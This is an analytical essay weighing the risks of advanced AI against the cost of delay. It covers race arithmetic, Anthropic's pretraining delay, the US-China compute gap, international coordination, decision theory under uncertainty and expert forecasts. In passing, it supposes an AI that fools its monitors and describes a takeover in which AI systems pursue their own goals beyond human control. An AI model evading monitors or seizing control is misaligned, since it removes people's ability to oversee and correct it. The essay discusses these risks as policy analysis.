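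In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley made a version of the argument that does concern catastrophe. Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% if a rival does. Anthropic stopping alone would then be a bad bet, even to someone who finds a 20% risk appalling.

### A race in numbers

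Suppose the leading developer's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and its rival's 10%, and that the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 6%. If the leader stopped altogether, the rival would certainly finish first and the risk would rise to 10%, which is consistent with the inevitability argument.

But the leader could also slow down without stopping. Suppose extra care cuts the risk from its own system to 3%:

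- If the delay raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 60%, the total risk is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 10%, or 7.2%. Caution has made the world more dangerous.
- If it raises the rival's chance only to 25%, the total risk is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4.75%. Caution has made the world safer.

Caution helps in this example as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below about 43%. How long the leader can delay depends on the size of its lead. The final gap is uncertain, so suppose the leader is equally likely to finish anywhere from 12 months ahead to 3 months behind. It then wins in 12 cases out of 15, which gives the original 80%. A delay of *d* months raises the rival's chance to (3 + *d*)/15, which is 25% after about three weeks and 60% after six months.

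The last column of the table shows a much closer race, in which the leader finishes between 4 months ahead and 1 month behind. The leader again starts with an 80% chance of winning.

| Leader's delay | Total risk if the lead could be up to 12 months | Total risk if it could be up to 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| Three weeks | 4.75% | 5.5% |
| Six weeks | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Three months | 5.8% | 8.6% |
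| Six months | 7.2% | 10% |

With the longer lead, the leader can afford to wait almost three and a half months. With the shorter one, it can afford about five weeks. (The table gives every delay the same safety benefit, which is unfair to the longer ones. A leader that could cut its own risk to 1% in six months should wait longer than one that needs only three weeks of work.)

The assumption that the rival is less careful matters as much as the size of the lead. If the rival's risk were 6% instead of 10%, the total risk would start at 5.2%, and caution would help unless the rival's chance of winning rose above 73%. In the close race, a six-week delay would then lower it to 4.4%. If the rival were as careful as the leader was before the delay, no delay that made the leader safer could raise the total risk. The inevitability argument is therefore much weaker when two companies have similar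 safety practices than when one is careful and the other is reckless.

Amodei thinks a leader can also change how careful its rivals are. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a safety practice once they lose recruits to a company that has it. In the example, persuading the rival to cut its risk from 10% to 7.5% would lower the total risk by half a point without any delay. Amodei admits that a company at the front sets better examples but also speeds up the whole field.

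### How long is the American lead?

Amodei, whom StanislavKrym quotes, estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table's first column of risks is therefore closer to the race between countries, and the second to the race between American companies.

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to examine one of China's largest AI data centres. The site, in Inner Mongolia, has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

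Chips are the main constraint. Somala and Bye (2026) write in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. They think American export controls on chipmaking make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

Chinese companies stayed within a year of the frontier with much less hardware, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, lists three things that helped them. They used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres just outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). In November, Washington and the American companies moved to block all three. Parekh puts the American lead at 3 to 6 months before the crackdown and 9 months after it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as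 models may fall behind*, also reports a possible gap of up to 9 months.

These are forecasts about measures only weeks old, and China also has advantages. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it close the gap. Plentiful power can partly make up for inefficient chips, but only if China has enough of them.

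Distillation also complicates the inevitability argument. A company that learns from a stronger model's outputs depends on someone else to build that model. If American companies slowed down, their imitators would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though by less. The more a rival's progress depends on copying, the more a leader can slow down without losing its lead. Theft also makes a rival's progress depend on the leader's. A rival that can steal the finished model is effectively level with the leader, so time spent protecting the model may lengthen the lead instead of shortening it.

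A lead of nine months would allow some caution, but not as long a delay as many critics want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China.

### What did Anthropic's delay buy?

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal the finished model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

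The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the next model will benefit from them.

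In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately to test the waiting periods.

| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
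| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

A waiting period does more than the training delay because it applies to every new AI model. But research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they don't confirm each other because both come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of wide ranges.

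Amodei had set a much higher target in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, where he wrote that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Like Bostrom, he thinks extra time is worth more now that researchers have capable models to study. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that year or two.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day figure, he revised Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h, while he himself advises stopping the car.

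But the estimate of two to three days also weakens the inevitability argument. If the delay shortens Anthropic's lead by only three days, it hardly improves any rival's chance of winning. In the example, the leader's own risk would have to fall only from 5% to 4.96% to make up for three lost days, or to 4.87% in the closer race. Six weeks of work on security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, though nobody has measured it. A company can therefore gain a little safety, but not a lot, with almost no harm to its position if it chooses measures that slow the race very little.

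The commercial cost also seems to have been small. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price can move for many reasons, but investors didn't see the delay as a disaster. ABC News adds that Anthropic had already been moving quickly. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

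Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later training stages it had already planned. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees' and might be able to determine this.

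### Does the prediction fulfil itself?

The first premise, that someone will soon build superintelligence anyway, can be partly self-fulfilling. If each company races because it expects the others to, they will all race, even if they would all prefer to go slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because profit steers technology and regulation changes what is profitable. He also notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it warns about, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

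Public statements can spread the belief between countries. After the September debate, a Chinese state newspaper published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused shared the goal of containing China. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude the same after hearing Trump say that whoever wins AI wins and seeing Amodei combine his call for coordination with support for export controls. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful, but they may also make China less willing to slow down.

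The Chinese government's attitude is less settled than Johnson's remark suggests. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The agreement is hard to reconcile with the view that China will never cooperate, although a hotline is far less than a treaty and a leader can praise safety in public while racing in private.

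A prediction of a race can be self-fulfilling and still be true. A company that stops believing in the race doesn't stop its competitors from racing, just as a depositor who trusts a bank can still lose everything if the other depositors panic. The race ends only if enough participants change course at about the same time and can see that the others have done so.

Governments have sometimes worked together to restrain dangerous technologies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Countries also used treaties to cut CFC production and destroy most of the world's declared chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Countries also gave up less in these cases than they would by restraining AI, because industry found substitutes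 for CFCs and nuclear weapons don't cure diseases. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

Compliance would be easier to check than it was at Soviet laboratories, at least for the largest projects. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity without visiting it. But satellites can't show what the chips are computing, or whether researchers elsewhere have found a method that needs fewer chips.

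### Slowing together

Most serious proposals don't call for one side to stop alone. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, calls for an international effort. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, commented that slowing down "works only if it is done internationally".

In the race example, two developers that slow equally keep their 80% and 20% chances of finishing first. The total risk then falls from 6% to 4.4% even if only the leader uses the time well. If the rival's risk also falls by two-fifths, from 10% to 6%, the total is 3.6%. The length of the lead no longer limits the delay, so the inevitability argument doesn't apply to a joint slowdown that both sides keep to. Supporters of that argument can only object that the sides won't agree or will cheat, or that enforcement would do more harm than good.

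Competition law is one obstacle to coordination between companies, because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products. A promise between competitors to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Congress could avoid the problem by requiring every company to slow down, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. But Johnson wants Congress to resist an emergency moratorium. The companies are therefore waiting for a government whose leaders cite China as a reason not to slow down.

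Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban dangerous research while leaving today's safe applications available. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research unilaterally as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. The pause could give up some of the American lead without winning an agreement, but the loss would be limited because the pause would end if China refused.

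The AI Futures Project's larger goal, set out in July 2026, is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). The project accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence forever. It denies only that superintelligence has to come soon, which is the part of the first premise that the inevitability argument depends on. If someone will eventually build it but governments can choose the decade, caution can still give researchers more years to work on safety.

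Such a long delay would cause many deaths if the optimists are right about medicine. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end all deaths. By the earlier break-even calculation, waiting until 2040 would have to lower the risk of extinction by 7.6 percentage points to save as many people alive today as it lost. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects ten years of work to halve it would accept the plan. Someone who puts it at 5% would reject it even if China signed, because eliminating the risk entirely would not save enough lives.

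## Do optimists give too little weight to the worst outcomes?

By these calculations, someone who puts the risk at 5% should reject a ten-year delay, and someone who puts it at 20% might accept one. But nobody knows the risk that precisely. Critics argue that optimists ignore how wrong their low estimates might be, and that the few cases where they are badly wrong could matter more than all the others.

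### How far can anyone trust a low estimate?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. To get the full probability, a reader has to include the chance that it isn't:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(sound) × *P*(catastrophe if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(catastrophe if flawed).

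If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Optimists about AI have no established theory or long record of similar cases to rely on, so a 10% chance that they have misjudged the danger seems modest.

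Suppose an optimist is 90% sure that the risk of extinction is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%. The risk to act on is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Expected deaths rise from 8 million, at a risk of 0.1%, to 167 million.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt could also lower an estimate, but point out that a very low estimate can hardly fall any further. If a pessimist is 90% sure that the risk is 20% and sees a 10% chance that it is 0.1%, the combined estimate is still about 18%.

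The optimist's result depends on how much credence a 20% estimate of the risk deserves. At 1% credence instead of 10%, the combined risk is only 0.3%. Someone who has studied the case for the 20% estimate and found several weak steps can fairly choose the lower credence. The same calculation should apply to restrictions. If there is a 10% chance that a pause would create a 3% risk of a war that kills everyone, and otherwise it would create none, the pause adds 0.3 percentage points of risk.

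Independent arguments make a low estimate more trustworthy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure of a theory, but physicists could also point out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

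No natural experiment has tested the risk from AI, but optimists have several separate arguments, for instance that progress will be slow, that alignment is easy and that monitors would catch a dangerous system. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that improved unexpectedly fast might also be better at fooling its monitors.

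Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to relying on averages at all. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 1.6%, but he emphasises that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, because the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The optimist in the example above is right that the risk is probably 0.1%, even though the average is 2.1%, as the critic says. For a decision that can't wait, the average is the better guide, because it includes the cases in which many people die.

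The spread of possible risks still matters because it makes information valuable. Suppose AI would prevent a tenth of deaths and a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk. The delay would lose 6.2 million lives. It would save 0.8 million if the risk is 0.1% and 160 million if the risk is 20%, for an average net saving of 10.5 million. If a quick, reliable test could show which risk is real, governments could delay AI only in the dangerous case, and the average net saving would rise to 15.4 million.

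### When do extreme outcomes dominate the sum?

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that extreme outcomes could overwhelm a cost-benefit calculation. He called the result the dismal theorem. It works as follows:

1. Nobody has much data on extreme warming, so people have to estimate how widely the outcomes vary as well as the average outcome.
2. This extra uncertainty produces a fat tail, which means that worse and worse outcomes become less likely only slowly.
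3. As consumption *c* falls towards zero, the value of an extra dollar, *c*^(−γ), rises without limit. (γ is risk aversion, as in Jones's model.)
4. The value of the dollar rises faster than the probability falls. Its expected value is therefore infinite, and society should sacrifice almost anything today to have slightly more in the future.

The third and fourth steps are easier to see with *y* = ln *c*. The value of the dollar is then e^(−γ*y*), which grows exponentially as *y* falls. In a normal distribution, the probability shrinks faster than the value grows. In Weitzman's distribution, the probability shrinks only like a power of *y*, so the product of value and probability grows without bound.

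For a simpler example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills 800,000 people, and smaller chances of disasters that kill 8 million, 80 million, 800 million and all 8 billion. The share of expected deaths that comes from extinction depends on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises.

| Fall in probability for each tenfold rise in deaths | Chance of extinction | Total expected deaths | Share from extinction |
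|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 in a billion | 89,000 | 0.01% |
| Tenfold | 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 20% |
| Twofold | 1 in 160 | 62 million | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts seem to think that the probability of an AI disaster falls slowly as the death toll rises. They gave a 62% chance of one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The probability falls 31-fold while the number of deaths rises 16-million-fold, so each tenfold rise in deaths divides the probability by about 1.6. The comparison is rough because the first forecast also covers disasters that do only financial damage. But if the experts are approximately right, an optimist who plans only for ordinary accidents leaves out most of the expected deaths.

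William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's infinite expected loss depends on special assumptions. The tail must be fat enough, and the harm to a person must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. People cross busy roads to save a minute, so they don't behave as if death were infinitely bad. If they did, they would spend everything they had on reducing a minuscule chance of an asteroid impact. Nordhaus added that in his own climate model, a catastrophe happened only if governments did nothing as the damage mounted.

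His first point applies to AI. Jones treats death as a large but finite loss, which is why he can recommend accepting some risk, and only 8 billion people are alive today. The expected loss is therefore finite, though extreme outcomes can still account for most of it. His second point is less reassuring, because a takeover might leave nobody able to respond. On the impersonal view, with the 10^23 possible lives in "Astronomical Waste", the loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it would outweigh everything else in the calculation.

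### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

Another approach avoids probabilities altogether. The maximin rule tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it would keep everyone at home for fear of a car crash. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to limit it to cases that meet certain conditions:

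- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI plausibly meets the first condition, and extinction clearly meets the third. Optimists and critics dispute the fourth, though anyone who thinks an AI takeover is as far-fetched as an alien invasion would have to explain why so many specialists disagree.

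The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy, comfortable 20-year-old might care little about getting better medicine a few years early, but someone with a fatal illness might care about that more than anything else, and anyone who expects AI to end ageing has an enormous amount to gain. Maximin is therefore a poor argument for never building advanced AI. It is a better argument for a short delay, since most people would still get the benefits, though people who are dying would lose the most.

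Maximin also supports caution only if the cautious option is safe. If a ban could lead to nuclear war, or to a secret project that loses control of its AI, its worst outcome may be as bad as that of going ahead. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer either option, unless someone can show that these outcomes are less realistic than a takeover.

### Does deep uncertainty favour going ahead?

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued almost the reverse in a blog essay, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that Americans had lived for decades without radical technological change and had come to think of this as normal. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels when they were new. He thought that people who had reasoned their way into fearing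 extinction were under an "illusion of predictability". In his view, people become more pessimistic the longer they speculate, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts. He concluded that "we should take the plunge."

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarised Cowen's reasoning as: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine. To test it, he imagined a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and considered three ways to defend Cowen:

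- **Inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero.** Alexander replied that someone could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and get a base rate near 100%.
- **Extinction is only one of 100 possible futures, so its chance is 1%.** People can make that number as small as they like by inventing more stories about friendly aliens.
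- **Nobody has proved the danger, so the chance is zero.** Some doctors reasoned this way early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when nobody had yet studied whether the virus spread between people.

Alexander was right that ignorance doesn't make anything safe. But his own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it 50%, has the same flaw as the 100 futures. Someone following it would give a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, but someone equally ignorant who was choosing among three outcomes, that AI will kill everyone, enrich everyone or change little, would give it a third. Alexander's actual estimate of 33% came from thinking about the subject, not from this rule.

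Cowen's remark about pessimism is also stronger than Alexander acknowledged. If stories of disaster are easier to construct than stories of adaptation, people who spend years on disaster stories will tend to overestimate the risk. This justifies discounting their estimates, but Cowen didn't say by how much. In a May 2023 interview, which he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he asked people worried about AI for a more convincing case and criticised their willingness to empower the state.

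Neither Cowen nor Yglesias seems to have moved far. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) wrote in September that Cowen had been challenging worriers to make predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias replied that they already had, and that their advice to buy Nvidia shares had paid off. Share prices are a weak test of the disagreement, because worriers and enthusiasts both expect AI to become extremely powerful and so buy the same shares, and because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out.

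According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander still puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. But Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, reports that Alexander has argued against careful companies stopping on their own and relying entirely on political action.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject Alexander's estimate along with everyone else's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up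 as numbers".

Those judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust on extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk, yet with a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who estimate extinction risk are a biased sample. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believed AI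 could change the world, and people who already fear extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

This problem extends to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to unusual ones. A model that predicts elections well may therefore be no better than anyone else at estimating the risk of human extinction.

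Narayanan and Kapoor rest their conclusion partly on political legitimacy. They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They think governments should instead choose policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible, and shouldn't restrict AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against treating 5% as a measurement. But they also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that prediction has no reference class either. A reader made this point in a comment on their essay, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Requiring a reference class would also rule out confident forecasts that AI will end ageing. This is a bigger problem for Barnett, who relies on very large medical benefits, than for Narayanan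 and Kapoor, who expect slow change.

Another reader pointed out that a government can't tell from a probability of doom what any particular measure would achieve. This complaint is fair when *p* is given without *r*, the share of the danger that a restriction removes. Forecasters could address it by estimating the risk both with and without the measure, though each estimate would still be a judgement.

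Governments still have to decide what to do about AI even if they can't trust any of the probability estimates. Gardiner's first condition for using maximin is that reliable probabilities are missing, so the stronger Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against relying on these estimates is, the closer AI comes to meeting his conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reject maximin by denying that a takeover is realistic or by pointing to what people would lose by following it.

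### Could a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that multiplying small probabilities by vast losses leads to something like Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. In a modern version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a mugger without a weapon promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward if you hand over your wallet. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours paying. If policy followed this reasoning, anyone could control it by inventing a large enough disaster.

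*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the people who warn about AI aren't claiming tiny probabilities. It compares them to the engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

This is a good reply when the risk is 2.1% and only people alive today count, since families insure their houses against smaller risks. It is much less convincing when a critic relies on 10^23 future lives. By that count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and nobody can tell whether a policy does that. Critics therefore have a more robust argument when they use risks of about a percent and count at most a few generations.

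Optimists add that there is also a small chance of very large benefits. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, but gives 10% credence to the view that it would prevent them all. On average, it would prevent 10.9%. To be justified, a year's delay would then have to lower the risk by 0.083 percentage points, instead of the 0.0076 needed if AI would prevent only 1% of deaths. The required reduction is about eleven times larger, but still only about 4% of a 2.1% risk.

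The best outcomes matter more if a delay might last forever. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and a pause would scare investors away and be hard to reverse.

With Bostrom's figures, each person gets 1,400 years of life if superintelligence is launched successfully, 40 without it and none if humanity goes extinct. On the person-affecting view, never getting superintelligence is therefore almost as bad as extinction. If a pause cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence by the same amount, it gains almost nothing.

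The weak step is the claim that a pause could mean the technology is never built. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. A pause that scared investors away for ten years would greatly harm people alive today, but their children could still build the technology.

### How far have events moved the estimates?

The AI Futures Project has tested its own model in public, with mixed results. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the group's scenario, AI 2027. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only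 slightly in August.

A much larger change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and from this Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up the work by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers slow down substantially. METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not be surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

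These forecasts are about the speed of AI progress, but speed also affects estimates of catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% should raise their estimate of that risk from 1.8% to 3.4%.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and considerably higher if developers race ahead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's reasons included the hundreds of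 mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month.

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, so his 10% isn't quite an estimate of extinction. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, which he thinks might take six to 12 months. If AI would end all deaths and a takeover would kill everyone, a pause of that length would have to remove 4% to 8% of a 10% risk to save as many lives as it lost.

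Several sceptics have not changed their minds after the same year. Steven Pinker, the psychologist who dismissed such scenarios in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake. In November he was still distinguishing AI safety, which he takes seriously, from "AI doom". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says AI carries many real risks but that extinction by 2030 isn't one of them. He was responding, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), to a former Anthropic employee's warning on television. Decker, whose post an AI company sponsored, sees "no realistic path" to extinction for at least three years.

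The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has moved further. He describes his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for late 2026. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes him as saying that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, seems to have already started. He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. He has revised his view of what AI can do, but people who share that view can still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

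A reader who can't tell whether Christiano or Decker is right can apply Ord and colleagues' formula. If they give 80% credence to there being no risk next year and 20% to Christiano's estimate of 10%, the combined risk is 2% for that year alone. A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence about who was right. Someone who starts with even odds between a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk should still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being correct after such a year.
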